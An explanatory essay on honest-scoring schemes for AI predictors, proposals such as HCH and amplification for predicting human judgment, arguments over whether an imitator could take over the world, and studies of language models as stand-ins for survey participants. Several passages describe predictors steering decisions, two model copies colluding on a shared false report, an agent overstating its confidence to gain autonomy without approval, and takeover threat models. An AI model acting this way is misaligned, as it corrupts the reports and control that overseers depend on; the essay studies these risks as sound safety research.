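Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, show that Hanson's original version rewards lying. Suppose a company is choosing between solar and wind energy, and the market gives solar a 2/3 chance of profit and wind a 2/5 chance. The last expert to trade agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is only 1/3. If the expert reports this, the company invests in wind and the expert earns nothing, because nobody will score the correction about solar. If the expert also claims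 that wind has no chance, the company invests in solar, and the expert can expect to earn 2/9 of a point for the correction.

The repair has two parts. The decision maker gives every action some chance of selection, which researchers call full support, and divides each score by that chance. If the decision maker takes action a with probability d(a) and then observes outcome o, the score is

S = s(q(a), o) / d(a),

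where q(a) is the report about a and s is any strictly proper scoring rule. This is the same correction that developers can use when they check some kinds of answers more often than others.

Suppose the decision maker takes the action with the higher reported chance 95% of the time and the other one 5% of the time, and each penalty is divided by the probability of taking that action. With honest reports, the expected penalty is 0.95 × (0.24/0.95) + 0.05 × (0.09/0.05) = 0.33. If the predictor reports 0.05 for A, A's expected penalty before the division rises to 0.24 + 0.55² = 0.5425, and the total becomes 0.5425 + 0.09 = 0.6325. The probabilities of selection cancel out, so the predictor can't gain by changing them, and the lie raises its expected penalty by 0.3025 however rarely the decision maker takes A.

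Chen, Kash and colleagues, in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, prove that full support is both necessary and sufficient for a decision market in which honesty is the only best report. The reason it is necessary is simple. If the decision maker never takes some action, two experts who disagree only about that action expect the same score from any given report. The same report is therefore best for both, and it can't be honest for both. (The result covers experts who care about the score of their current prediction. An expert who can trade again later might still mislead the others and profit from correcting them.)

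In *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems*, Wang and Pfeiffer (2022) simulated agents that each held part of the information about a decision problem, and found that the agents could learn to solve it from scores of this kind.

The obvious drawback is that people must sometimes take an action they believe is worse. In the example, the chance of success falls from 60% to 57.5%. That loss is small, but in some decisions the worse action is a catastrophe that nobody should risk even once. Chen and colleagues give the example of a manager choosing between two software developers, and say that occasionally hiring the slower one is "simply not credible behavior". If experts don't believe the manager would do it, the incentive disappears.

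Making the bad action rarer also raises the largest possible payment, which grows without limit as the action's probability approaches zero. At a probability of 1 in 1,000, weighting turns a Brier penalty of up to 1 into a penalty of up to 1,000. A decision maker's budget therefore sets a minimum probability for every action. If the largest payment before weighting is $100 and the budget is $2,000, that minimum is 5%. Hudson adds that people may not know the exact probabilities with which they choose each action, and that training a model on very rare actions takes a very large amount of data.

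### Scoring predictors against each other

Hudson's repair lets the decision maker always take the best action. It uses at least two predictors and scores each on how much better it does than the others. With n predictors, predictor i receives

Sᵢ = s(qᵢ(a), o) − (1/(n − 1)) × Σ s(qⱼ(a), o),

where the sum covers all the other predictors and a is the action taken. The scores always add up to zero. If an easily predicted action raises everyone's accuracy equally, nobody gains from it.

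The decision maker also needs a rule for when predictors disagree. In Hudson's main version, the decision maker compares actions by the most favorable prediction each one receives and takes the best. Suppose two predictors both report 0.05 for A and 0.10 for B. The decision maker takes B, and each predictor scores zero. If one predictor changes its report for A to the honest 0.6, the decision maker takes A. The honest predictor's expected penalty is then 0.24 and the other's is 0.5425, so the honest predictor gains 0.3025 and the other loses the same amount.

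Exaggeration also fails. If both predictors report 0.9 for B, the decision maker takes B. If one switches to the honest 0.1, the decision maker still takes B because of the other's report. The honest predictor's penalty is then 0.09, while the other's is 0.09 + 0.8² = 0.73.

Hudson's main theorem concerns equilibria, which are sets of reports in which no predictor could gain by changing only its own report. Honest reporting by everyone is an equilibrium. In every equilibrium, the decision maker takes the best action and all the reports about that action are honest. Hudson also proves that no other form of scoring that treats all outcomes alike can achieve such a result, so honest incentives are unlikely to arise by accident.

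The theorem assumes that all the predictors know the true probabilities for every action, and that each cares only about its own expected score. The second assumption matters for a predictor that is accurate only to gain influence. Two copies of a model with a shared goal could give the same false report about A and each score zero. Either copy could raise its expected score by changing its report, but it wouldn't do so if it valued the goal more.

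The theorem also doesn't guarantee honesty about actions that nobody takes. Both predictors could report 0.3 for B instead of 0.1, and neither would lose anything, since the decision maker would still take A. Very large errors are riskier for a predictor, because its rival may be able to gain by getting the decision maker to try the action. To get honest reports about more actions, the decision maker can choose at random among those that seem acceptable. Unlike a decision market with full support, this never requires taking a terrible action. Another rule guarantees honesty about every action by always testing one on which the predictors disagree. But it relies heavily on the predictors knowing the true probabilities, because even slight errors would make the choice of action random.

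Hudson shows that a decision maker with many possible actions can split them into two groups, ask which group leads to the better result, and repeat the process within the better group. For 1,000 actions, this takes about ten comparisons, so the decision maker doesn't have to ask about each action separately.

Hudson tested joint scoring in an artificial environment with eight actions and eight outcomes. A randomly initialized network supplied the true probabilities, and a simulated decision maker tended to choose actions whose predicted outcomes it valued more. Training accounted for how each report changed the decision, so the model had a direct incentive to steer the decision. A model scored alone became very accurate about the actions chosen. Its accuracy across all actions rose at first, then fell sharply, and the decision maker's results stopped improving at about the same time. Under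 joint scoring, both kinds of accuracy increased and the results kept improving.

In a second experiment, Hudson started with a model that had already learned to steer. One version of joint scoring compared the model with an exact copy, and worked about as well as leaving the decision's effects out of training. Another compared two slightly different predictions from the same model, made by randomly switching off parts of the network. This second version reduced steering faster and further than leaving the effects out, though its advantage over the exact-copy version wasn't statistically significant. In a setting this simple, developers could get much of the benefit by training only on past data. Joint scoring would matter more if steering came from a model's own search or from competition between models, which the experiment didn't test.

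Predictors' incentives also depend on how the competition rewards them. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) cites work on forecasting contests in which a prize for first place leads forecasters to exaggerate. Hudson's formula sets the reward to the difference in scores, and developers would create a different incentive if they ran many predictors and kept only the winner.

### Rewarding results and correcting for difficulty

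A decision maker who knows what they want can also reward the predictor for the result. In the example with A and B, a predictor that earns 1 point for every success expects 0.6 points if the decision maker takes A and 0.1 if they take B. However, this reward doesn't require accurate probabilities, because the predictor could report 0.9 for A and earn just as much.

Boeken and colleagues fix this by adding a small proper score for the action taken. It must be smaller than the gap in expected value between any two actions, which is 0.5 here. Suppose the predictor also receives 0.4 × (1 − Brier penalty). It then earns 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.76 = 0.904 for honest reports and 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.91 = 0.464 for the lie that leads to B. Exaggerating A's chances now lowers the score too. The method requires a numerical measure of what the decision maker wants and a known minimum gap between the actions. Hudson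 points out that people's values are hard to specify, and that an outcome might change what they want or their ability to report it.

Boeken and colleagues offer another method that doesn't need such a measure. It subtracts the part of the penalty that comes from unavoidable uncertainty, so that a predictable action no longer has an advantage. If people take an action n times under the same forecast q and it succeeds in a fraction f of them, the penalty is

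(f − q)² − f(1 − f)/(n − 1).

On average, this equals the squared error of the forecast. An honest predictor expects a penalty of zero whether the decision maker takes A or B, so it gains nothing by steering the decision maker toward B. But a false report about A also receives no penalty if nobody takes A. The method needs at least two outcomes for each action it scores, which a hospital may be able to provide but a single election can't.

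*Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) treats full support, joint scoring and several other repairs as interchangeable ways to score a report against an outcome that doesn't depend on it. Such an outcome may not be enough if the predictor gains something besides its score from the report. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* considers an AI agent whose stated confidence determines how much it may do without approval. People observe the outcome of every task and score every report. If the agent's true confidence is 80%, stating 90% raises its expected Brier penalty by only 0.01, so it will exaggerate whenever it values the extra autonomy more than that.

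## Proposals for predicting human judgment

All the scoring methods above need an outcome, and many questions have none. One option is to predict a human judgment instead, because people can supply it. For example, nobody can look up whether a program hides a flaw that no reviewer can find, but developers can have the predictor forecast an engineer's verdict on the program, then show the program to the engineer and score the forecast against the actual verdict.

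In the earlier examples, a system that predicted the engineer's verdict had the wrong target because the developers wanted to know about the program. If they instead want to know what the engineer would say, the same system is faithful. How useful its answers are depends on whose judgment the developers have it predict and how much time and help that person gets.

People are also fairly well understood. Humanity has so far survived its many careless and malicious people, but nobody has comparable experience with powerful AI systems that have aims of their own. Hubinger and colleagues therefore want users to ask predictors about people rather than about other AI systems.

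The proposals differ in how far they go beyond answers that real people have given.

| Proposal | What the predictor estimates | What can score it | What nobody can score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Imitation | A person's next action | Records of what people did | Actions in new situations that no person faces |
| Long reflection | A person's verdict after, say, a thousand years | Verdicts after hours, weeks or years | Verdicts after longer than a life |
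| HCH | The answer of a person who can consult endless copies | Small versions with real people | The endless version |
| Amplification | The answer of a person who consults the current model | Real people who use that model | Whether repeated rounds lead to good judgment |
| Research without AI | What researchers would write in an invented world | Text that people really published | Text from the invented world |

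### The next action and the final verdict

In imitation learning, developers record what people did in many situations, such as the next command an engineer typed, and train a predictor on those records. To use the predictor, they sample an action from its predicted probabilities, carry it out, and repeat. The logarithmic score works well during training because every recorded situation comes with a recorded action. After training, the predictor's own actions help determine which situations it encounters, and there is no record of what a person did in those situations.

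A more ambitious goal is to predict what a person would conclude after thinking for much longer. Developers can collect people's verdicts after a minute, a day and a month, and score predictions of the later ones. This resembles Christiano's forecaster, which moves from predicting one day ahead to predicting 100 days ahead, and it works for as long as developers can keep collecting the verdicts.

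No one can observe the verdict a person would reach after a thousand years. That verdict also isn't well defined until someone specifies details such as whether the person stays healthy, whom they talk to, and what they forget. Two sensible sets of details could lead the same person to opposite conclusions.

*Implementing our considered judgment* defines a person's considered judgment by a test of consistency instead of a long period of reflection. A person gets a few days to answer a question and may consult a function J, which answers any question. R[J] denotes the answers the person gives with J's help. Since the person can consult J as often as they like, R[J] should be at least as good as J. If R[J] = J, further reflection changes nothing, and J counts as the person's considered judgment. At least one such J always exists if J may give random answers, but there may be several, and the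 definition doesn't specify which one to use.

### A person who consults copies

Christiano's *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018) describes a person, Hugh, with a machine that answers questions exactly as he would if he had the same machine. In effect, Hugh consults copies of himself, who consult further copies, and so on without end. Christiano calls this HCH. He considered it his best precise definition of a person's "enlightened judgment", though he thought it had plenty of problems.

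The copies help only if they divide the work. If each copy passed on the whole task, nobody would ever do any of it. Suppose Hugh has to add up 1,024 numbers but is willing to add only two numbers himself. He splits the list in half, asks a different copy to total each half, and adds the two results. The copies do the same with their shorter lists. Hugh has the answer after ten levels and 1,023 additions.

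Research is harder to divide into small tasks than addition. A commenter on the post asked what HCH could achieve with ten levels if each copy had one day and ten questions. That comes to about 1.1 billion days of work, or three million years, but no copy works for more than a day. Christiano guessed that this might be enough to get from no calculus to general relativity, at least if the copies could also pass along pointers to other material. He added that most people are less optimistic. The commenter replied that a day isn't long enough even to become fluent in calculus.

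Nobody can run HCH, so nobody can score a prediction of it. Christiano defines a version that developers can approximate. For a prediction algorithm P, HCHᴾ is P's prediction of what a person would say after consulting HCHᴾ. He stresses that this is quite different from P's prediction of HCH. HCHᴾ will usually predict less well but is easier to build. The difference matters for faithfulness because developers can give a real person a question and access to the current system, then compare the person's answer with the system's.

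Iterated amplification is a training method meant to approach HCH in this way. Developers first train a model to predict a person's unaided answers. The person then answers harder questions by splitting them into parts and asking the model about each part, and the developers train a second model on those answers. The person works with the second model to produce data for a third, and so on. In the notation above, each round replaces J with an approximation of R[J].

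If the rounds converge, the result may still be bad. One commenter imagined a "universal answer" that would pass the consistency test because it brainwashes whoever reads it into giving the same answer. Christiano agreed that HCH has more than one solution unless the chains of questions end. He thought that if one of the solutions is bad, somebody has to rule it out rather than count on training to find a good one.

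The addition example has only one solution, because the lists keep getting shorter. Hubinger and colleagues expect amplification also to have only one solution in theory, if people always break questions into strictly smaller ones. In practice, people will sometimes fail to do this, and the outcome may then depend on how the early models happened to answer. The later models also train on data that AI systems helped to produce, which makes them more likely to predict an AI author. If one model in the sequence starts predicting a hostile AI, it could corrupt every model after it.

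One reason for optimism, according to Hubinger and colleagues, is that an early model might recognize the procedure and predict its final result directly. This would save time and should be no worse than running the procedure, since the developers were going to get that result anyway. But this holds only if the early predictions don't change the final result.

### Researchers in a world without AI

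Hubinger and colleagues see no reason to expect imitation to exceed the people in its training data. The requests they designed for human research can go further, because they can ask for the work of researchers better than any in the predictor's training data, provided its model of the world allows for such people.

Predicting human judgment can reach at most the "max human" level, roughly what a group of highly capable people could accomplish in ideal conditions over perhaps five years. Even a much more modest version could help. For example, a model might predict what one researcher would do over a long run of their best days, always well rested and in a good mood.

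Predicting research also demands less than doing it in the world. The survivors of an imagined nuclear war might work out how to make AI safe, and readers in the real world could use the result even if the survivors had no means of doing so.

However, predicted people may notice that something is odd. In one of the paper's examples, a company gets its business decisions from a simulated interview with Bill Gates. The predicted Gates might work out from the questions that a company is acting on his answers, and conclude that he is in a simulation. It isn't clear how he would react. A model could predict people who never notice anything odd, but they might then behave less like real people.

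Faithful prediction can also conflict with truthfulness. If a model predicts what a helpful person would say, and a user asks it whether it is human, the faithful prediction is "yes", which is false. Hubinger and colleagues suggest having a second model rewrite the answers as coming from an AI.

### Would an imitator do what no person has done?

Cohen argues, in a paper with Marcus Hutter for *AI Magazine*, that an advanced imitator would very probably not cause human extinction. No person has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people would accept human extinction if they had such control. An imitator that took control and let humanity die would therefore be an extremely poor imitation, and anyone could tell it from a person. Since an advanced imitator is by definition good at imitating, Cohen thinks anyone who predicts catastrophe should explain carefully how it would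 happen.

One objection is that people may have failed to take over the world only because they couldn't. If so, the records contain no evidence about what people do with that much power. This matters little for an imitator with ordinary human abilities, which couldn't take over either, but it matters more for a million imitators running at a thousand times human speed, or for predicted researchers more capable than anyone who has lived. In those cases, the argument depends mostly on the claim that few people would accept extinction. I find that claim plausible, but it doesn't rule out tyranny.

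David Krueger raised a different worry in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019). A flexible model that learns to imitate human decisions should also learn something like the planning process behind them. In Cohen's version of the argument, "achieve X in the best possible way" is often a simpler rule than "achieve X as a person would". An imitator might learn the simpler rule, and the best way to guarantee almost any goal might begin with taking control of everything.

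Cohen replies that the imitator has to predict all the data, and that a rule that people act like people most of the time but plan perfectly in a few contexts is cumbersome. Cohen also argues that nobody has ever planned perfectly in the sense that worries Krueger, since even the people who make ever smaller computer chips don't first take over the world to make sure they succeed.

The logarithmic score supports this reply. A rule that predicts that chess players always choose the best move gives any blunder zero probability, so a single recorded blunder brings an infinite penalty. The data are much less informative about a rule with human-level planning and a slightly wrong goal. If the wrong goal and the right one lead to the same action in nearly every recorded case, the records barely change the odds between them.

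Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, also objects that a system able to simulate human planning must contain the ability to plan. Cohen accepts this but points out that planning isn't acting. A planning routine takes in a goal, some possible actions and a description of their effects, and returns a plan. If it works out which emails would get a batch of computers made, the result is a set of values in memory. The imitator sends those emails only if a person in that situation would.

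Yudkowsky also argued that a good predictor has to decide what to think about, and that whatever makes those decisions might seek more computing power in the outside world. Cohen's point that such choices have only ever affected the computation applies here too. He adds that the decision-making part couldn't learn how its choices affect the outside world even from detailed knowledge of Earth, including the computer itself. To compare its options, it needs to know what would follow from choices it doesn't make, which a description of the actual world leaves out. Connecting possible choices to their effects on the outside world therefore takes extra machinery, which never improved a prediction.

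Hubinger and colleagues take this danger more seriously. They expect any strong predictor to manage its own computing resources, and they worry that it might come to treat the rest of the world as one of them. They doubt that behavioral tests could reveal this unless the testers deceived the model about its situation.

In a 2022 short story, Gwern Branwen imagined a model that comes to believe it is the AI in a story about an AI takeover, and continues the story. Cohen answers that a human author of such a story would describe the takeover only in outline, because no author knows how to carry one out. An imitator of that author would do the same, and connecting its output to the internet wouldn't make the plan work. This answer doesn't cover a predictor that attributes the text to an AI instead of a human author.

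(Cohen's other two replies concern agents inside short programs and networks with hidden goals.)

None of this protects a system that developers train further to earn rewards, and Cohen himself considers long-term planning agents dangerous. Developers can penalize the system for moving away from the original predictor, but Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this penalty doesn't reliably restrain it when the original is a Bayesian imitator. The imitator's predictions of what the person would do are uncertain in unfamiliar situations, so it assigns some probability to actions the person would never take.

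Suppose the person would take some harmful action once in a trillion times, but the uncertain imitator gives it a probability of 1%. The usual penalty for always taking an action is −ln p, where p is the imitator's probability for that action. The penalty here is 4.6, which a moderate reward can outweigh, whereas a perfect imitator would make it 27.6. The same paper proposes a stricter principle, "Don't do anything I mightn't do", based on an imitator that asks for help when it is uncertain.

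### When predictions feed later predictions

Most of these proposals build predictions on other predictions. An imitator continues from its own last action, and every level of HCHᴾ relies on answers from the level below. Suppose each step has a 99.9% chance of matching what the person would have done, and one mismatch makes the whole run unfaithful. Then a 1,000-step run stays faithful with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. For Hugh's 1,023 additions, the figure is 36%.

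A real process may recover from a mismatch, for example if Hugh notices that a subtotal is impossibly large. He could also ask three copies of the predictor every question and take the majority answer. If their errors were independent, the chance of getting all 1,000 steps right would rise to 99.7%, but copies tend to make the same mistakes.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved the classical bound on how bad this can get. Let ε be the imitator's average error rate in situations that the person brought about, let T be the number of steps, and let each step cost at most 1. The imitator's expected total cost then exceeds the person's by at most

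εT².

One factor of T counts the opportunities to make an error, and the other counts the steps that an error can spoil. An error rate of 0.1% over 100 steps gives only 0.1 expected errors, but the bound allows an extra loss of 10. The usual example is driving. Good drivers rarely leave their lane, so their records contain few examples of getting back into it, and an imitator that drifts out may keep drifting.

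A year later, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell published DAgger, a remedy in which the imitator acts and the person says what they would have done in each situation it reaches. Developers then add those answers to the training data. After enough rounds, the extra loss is roughly uεT, where ε is now the error rate in the situations the imitator itself reaches and u is the most loss that one error can add if the person takes over afterwards. DAgger suits HCHᴾ, since developers can put any question from the tree to a real person. It doesn't help with the 600th year of a predicted reflection, because nobody can say what they would think then.

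Later results weaken the dependence on length. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, analyze ordinary imitation with the logarithmic score. Suppose the person's choices are predictable, one of N candidate models describes them exactly, and developers have n complete recordings. The imitator's expected shortfall is then on the order of

R × ln(N)/n,

where R is the most that a whole run can earn. T doesn't appear, because longer recordings also contain more steps to learn from. Length still matters if longer runs put more at stake, or if each step needs its own rule, which makes N grow with T. When the person's choices are partly random, the shortfall can shrink more slowly, in proportion to 1/√n.

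The logarithmic score helps because its penalties add up over a run. Let D be the imitator's expected total penalty, in natural-log units, beyond that of a predictor that knew the person's true probabilities. D comes entirely from runs in which the person acts. Yet it also limits what the imitator does when it runs alone from the same kinds of starting point. For any event, the imitator's probability and the person's differ by at most √(D/2). If the person never does a certain thing, the imitator does it with probability at most

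1 − e^(−D).

The imitator that gives each of a predictable person's actions a probability of 99.9% has a D of about 1 after 1,000 steps, so the formula gives the same 63% chance of going off course. If D is 0.02, the limit is about 2%.

This makes Cohen's argument quantitative. If no person would ever take over the world, an imitator with a D of 0.02 would do so in at most 2% of its runs. That guarantee is far too weak for a system that will run a million times, and it no longer holds if people use the imitator in situations unlike the recorded ones. An imitator with a very small D could still take a catastrophic action, just as a predictor that meets the 10-bit bound could still make a single bad prediction.

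### The person's own errors, and cases without data

A perfect prediction of the engineer misses the bugs that the engineer always misses, and a thousand copies checking one another's work may all miss them too. Copies can also spread mistakes, because a persuasive but mistaken argument that convinces one copy of Hugh will probably convince every other copy that reads it.

Defenders of these proposals answer that the predictor's target can be more considered than a hurried verdict. Long reflection and HCH both give the person more chances to find a mistake, and Hubinger and colleagues can ask for better researchers. Christiano hopes that the result will match the person's enlightened judgment if the person is prudent enough, but he thinks a more guarded person makes the system more likely to reflect that person's interests and also less capable. He also suspects that HCHᴾ can't make full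 use of the predictor's abilities.

Cohen's argument makes a weaker assumption about people. It requires only that they don't bring about human extinction, a standard fallible people can meet. But it gives no reason to believe what the imitator writes about a difficult program.

A separate problem is that there are no data on anyone who has reflected for a thousand years or received answers from a billion copies of themselves. Developers might have excellent data on how people's views change over a month, but two predictors that fit those data equally well could disagree about whether the views eventually settle or keep drifting. Developers couldn't use the data to choose between them.

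The best answer is to predict the process one step at a time. At each step of HCHᴾ, the predictor only has to predict what somebody would say after perhaps a day with one question and a few answers from the system, which is a fairly ordinary situation. Developers can draw steps at random from the trees that people actually use and give them to a real person. The messages deep in a tree may become strange, but random checks will include some of the strange ones. These checks test whether each copy answers as the person would, but not whether the person would accept the answer at the top of the tree after a real lifetime of thought.

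Hubinger and colleagues instead limit how far the invented case departs from the record. A model predicting a five-year research project can draw on the many that people have completed, whereas it has no such precedents for the thousand-year verdict. The user can also choose the most plausible circumstances that serve the purpose.

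## How well language models predict people in new conditions

The proposals for predicting human judgment need a predictor that is accurate in situations where nobody will record what people do. Researchers already use language models in a modest version of this role, as behavioral proxies, which take the place of people in a survey or experiment. A researcher can ask the model how people would vote, bargain or respond to a new rule without recruiting anyone. Real people have taken part in many of the same surveys and experiments, so researchers can measure the proxies' accuracy.

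What a test shows about a proxy depends on how the test data differ from the training data. Suppose researchers run a bidding game with 500 people, train a proxy on 400 of them and test it on the other 100. A good result shows that the proxy can predict new people in an old experiment, but not how well it would do if the rules changed, since all 500 people played by the same rules. To test that, the researchers have to change the rules, recruit more players and compare their choices with the proxy's predictions. Only this second test resembles using a proxy without checks, because people who already have data from the exact situation they care about have little need for a proxy.

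### Four kinds of accuracy

Even in a familiar survey, a language model can predict the average answer well without predicting how people's answers differ. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), an audit of simulated survey respondents, describes a case in which thirty people rated the statement "I don't like changes" from 1 to 5. Eight chose 1, thirteen chose 2, eight chose 3 and one chose 4, so the average was 2.07. One model, working from descriptions of these people, answered 2 in 552 of its 560 attempts. Its average was almost exactly right, but its answers didn't show how many people would choose 1 or 3, or which people would.

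Common accuracy measures can hide this. Someone who predicted 2 for all thirty people would be off by 0.6 points on average. That would score 85 on a scale where 100 means no error and 0 means the largest possible error.

Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, separate three levels of accuracy. A proxy can match the average answer to each question, the spread of people's answers (how much they vary and in what pattern), or each person's own answer. Shuffling a proxy's predictions among the participants leaves the averages and the spread unchanged but makes the predictions for individuals useless.

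Experiments add a fourth quantity, the treatment effect: how much the average changes when the experimenters change something. Suppose 50% of people would share a news story, and 47% would share it if it carried a warning label. A proxy that predicts 60% and 57% is 10 points too high on both averages but correctly predicts that the label reduces sharing by 3 points. A proxy that predicts 49% and 50% is much closer on the averages but wrongly predicts that the label increases sharing.

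Ahn and colleagues reviewed 52 papers that apply proxies to data. By their criteria, 35 tested only averages, 11 tested the spread, and 6 compared predictions with each participant's answers to several questions. None of the six reported whether the proxy did better than predicting the average answer for everyone.

### Predicting a particular person

Ahn and colleagues compared the simple average with the proxies on four public datasets, and the average did better every time, by 1.1 to 2.9 points out of 100. The average used no information about the person, while the proxies had descriptions ranging from basic demographics to long records of earlier survey answers.

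The researchers then subtracted the average human answer to each question from both the real answers and the predictions, leaving how far each person departs from the average. The proxies' predictions accounted for only 1.8% to 10.8% of the variation in these departures. The proxies did make some use of the descriptions. In one dataset, their predictions accounted for 0.1% of the variation with no description, 2.2% with demographics and 4.4% with the full survey record. The figure fell to nearly zero when the researchers matched each prediction with a different participant.

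People may also be inconsistent, in which case no proxy could predict them well. One dataset lets us separate this from a failure of the proxy, because its participants answered the same questions twice, about four weeks apart. About 61% of the variation in how their answers differed from the average was stable. Most of this stable variation was specific to particular questions, as when someone likes jazz more than most people do but dislikes cilantro, and very little came from a general tendency to give high or low answers. A person's earlier answers recovered 58% of the stable, question-specific variation, while the proxy recovered about 10%.

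The comparison with earlier answers sets a higher bar for the proxy than it seems to, because the proxy never received the person's answer to the same question. It shows that there is something stable to predict, but not that it can be predicted from other information. A fairer reference is a simple regression that used the same survey records but also learned from other people's answers to the question. It accounted for 9% and 15% of the departures in two datasets, compared with 4% and 5% for the proxies. But the regression can't be used for a new question, because it needs answers that people have already given to that question.

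Researchers have reached opposite conclusions about the same proxies because they used different measures. One team reported that the proxies predicted people's answers almost as well as people reproduced their own. In Ahn and colleagues' reconstruction, the proxies reached 89% of that level, but predicting the average answer for everyone reached 93%. A second team measured how well the predictions distinguished between people on each question and found a correlation of only about 0.2.

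Training a language model on human answers can improve its predictions of how a group's answers are distributed without improving its predictions of individuals' answers. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues collected 2.9 million answers from 210 experiments and trained models on the answers from 170 of the experiments (*Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*). In experiments outside the training set, their best model's predictions aligned 36% better with the distribution of human answers. Ahn and colleagues tested how well two models from the same project predicted individuals' answers. One accounted for 7.6% of people's departures from the average in the experiments it had trained on, but only 0.7% in the others, where an ordinary model without this training accounted for 1.8%. The second did about as well as the ordinary model.

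*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found that many models' predictions of a person's answers to personality questionnaires stayed close to what people in general would answer, or to the model's own default answers. GPT-4 was the most convincing exception.

These results matter most for a scheme such as HCH, which has to predict a specific person. But they come from questionnaires, and predictions may be better where the person's record covers the topic. The proxy recovered roughly a quarter of the stable, question-specific variation on ten questions about which policies people support, but less than 1% on the other 29 questions.

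### Predicting the effect of a change

Language models do better at predicting treatment effects, at least their direction and relative size. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate how representative samples of Americans would respond in 70 survey experiments. The predicted effects correlated at 0.85 with the 476 actual effects, matching or beating the accuracy of human forecasters.

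A high correlation means that the proxy can tell large effects from small ones, not that it gets their sizes right. If it predicted every effect to be exactly three times its true size, the correlation would still be 1. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) reports that language models overestimated the effects, both in these experiments and in another set of 156. In that second set, models reproduced the direction and statistical significance of up to 81% of the main effects. But depending on the model, they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that hadn't been significant with people.

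One possible explanation is that the models have learned to estimate what a paper would report instead of what people would do, because they were trained on text about experiments and journals tend to publish significant results. The two usually agree for a published success but differ for a treatment that has no effect.

*Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (Hoq and Weninger, 2026) shows how much the size of a predicted effect can depend on the model. In the experiment, 522 people rated the accuracy of political headlines, some with a credibility label from an AI system and some without. The label accounted for about 0.3% of the variation in people's ratings, compared with 0.2% for GPT-5.2 and 16.8% for a small Llama model. Both models got the direction of the effect right, so a researcher who only wanted to know whether labels raise ratings could have used either.

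Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2025), in *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, repeated nine experiments on business decisions, such as how much stock to order, using language models to simulate the participants. The models often reproduced the original findings, but the range and shape of their answers frequently differed from people's. This is a serious fault if a few extreme decisions cause most of the problems, for example if one buyer panics and orders a warehouse's entire stock.

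### What assistant training does to a proxy

Most researchers use assistants as proxies for people because assistants are easy to prompt. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, tested whether this choice works well. They assembled Psych-201, a collection of transcripts from hundreds of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants and nearly 26 million responses. They used the logarithmic score to measure how much probability each model gave to each participant's actual next response. In almost every comparison, the original model, trained only to predict text, scored better than the assistant that developers had made from it.

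The average drop was small, at 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for models trained to reason step by step, but it has been growing. In Alibaba's Qwen family, it rose from 0.02 in the second generation to 0.16 in version 3.5, even as the original models got better at predicting people. The assistants' most probable answer also matched people's choices less often, which wouldn't have happened if the assistants had only become more decisive. Descriptions of the participant, such as age, nationality and education, made almost no difference to either kind of model.

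This is some evidence on whether assistants remain conditional predictors. If assistant training only added a condition such as "this is a helpful answer", we might expect a transcript of a psychology experiment to bring back the original predictions. The drop is small, so the transcript mostly does this, but not completely.

*SIMBENCH* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) tested 45 models on 20 datasets, including moral dilemmas, economic choices and opinion surveys from around the world. Each model had to predict what share of a group chose each answer. A score of 0 means the prediction was no better than giving every answer the same probability, and 100 means a perfect match. For example, if people split 80% to 20%, a 50% to 50% prediction is off by 30 points. A model that predicts 65% to 35% is off by 15, so it scores about 50. The best model, the assistant Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8.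 The best model without assistant training scored 15.9, and ten of the 45 scored below zero.

Hu and colleagues asked assistants to state the percentages in words, whereas Binz and colleagues measured the probability that models gave to a particular person's next response. An assistant may forecast a group well but simulate its individual members less well. Hu and colleagues also found that assistant training improved predictions on questions where most people agree and worsened them on questions that divide people, because assistants tend to concentrate their probability on one answer. Assistants are therefore weakest where a user needs to know how divided people are. The models tested are now old, and newer ones may well do better, since scores rose steadily with model size. Letting the models reason for longer didn't help.

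Developers can also train a model specifically to behave like people. In *ODYSSIM*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) took a model without assistant training and trained it on 21.4 million interactions from 62 datasets. They then tested it on τ-bench, in which AI agents use software tools to serve customers and another model plays the customer. Although the model had not been trained on this task, it scored 93.2 for how closely its reactions matched those of real users, compared with 93.5 for real users themselves. It scored higher than every other model tested.

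This is the most favorable result for transfer to a new setting. But the training data included many records of people talking to AI systems, so the model had seen this activity before, though not in this setting. The score also measures only how a simulated customer reacts in conversation, not whether the model could predict outcomes such as how many customers would leave after a change in the refund policy.

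### Tests that hide a failure

A test may appear to use new material when it doesn't. *Snake Oil or Panacea?* (Schlegelmilch and Dome, 2026) examined a popular method that turns a text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and fits a regression from those numbers to people's responses. One earlier study had applied the method to written descriptions of 777 diseases to predict how severe people would judge each disease to be.

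When Schlegelmilch and Dome withheld a random third of the diseases, the predictions correlated at about 0.7 with people's ratings. When they withheld the most severe or least severe third instead, the predictions failed, and in some cases the trend reversed. A disease withheld at random usually has others of similar severity in the training data, so the regression can place it between them, which it can't do for a disease more severe than any in that data.

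Choosing test cases by their answers is a harsh test because ratings within a narrow band are close together, so random noise will weaken the correlation for any predictor. But noise doesn't explain the reversals, which also appeared in artificial data where the researchers had built a clear relationship into the texts. The regression could also fit relationships that made no sense. After the researchers bent the severity ratings into a V shape, the disease descriptions still predicted the bent ratings with a correlation of 0.38 on a random third.

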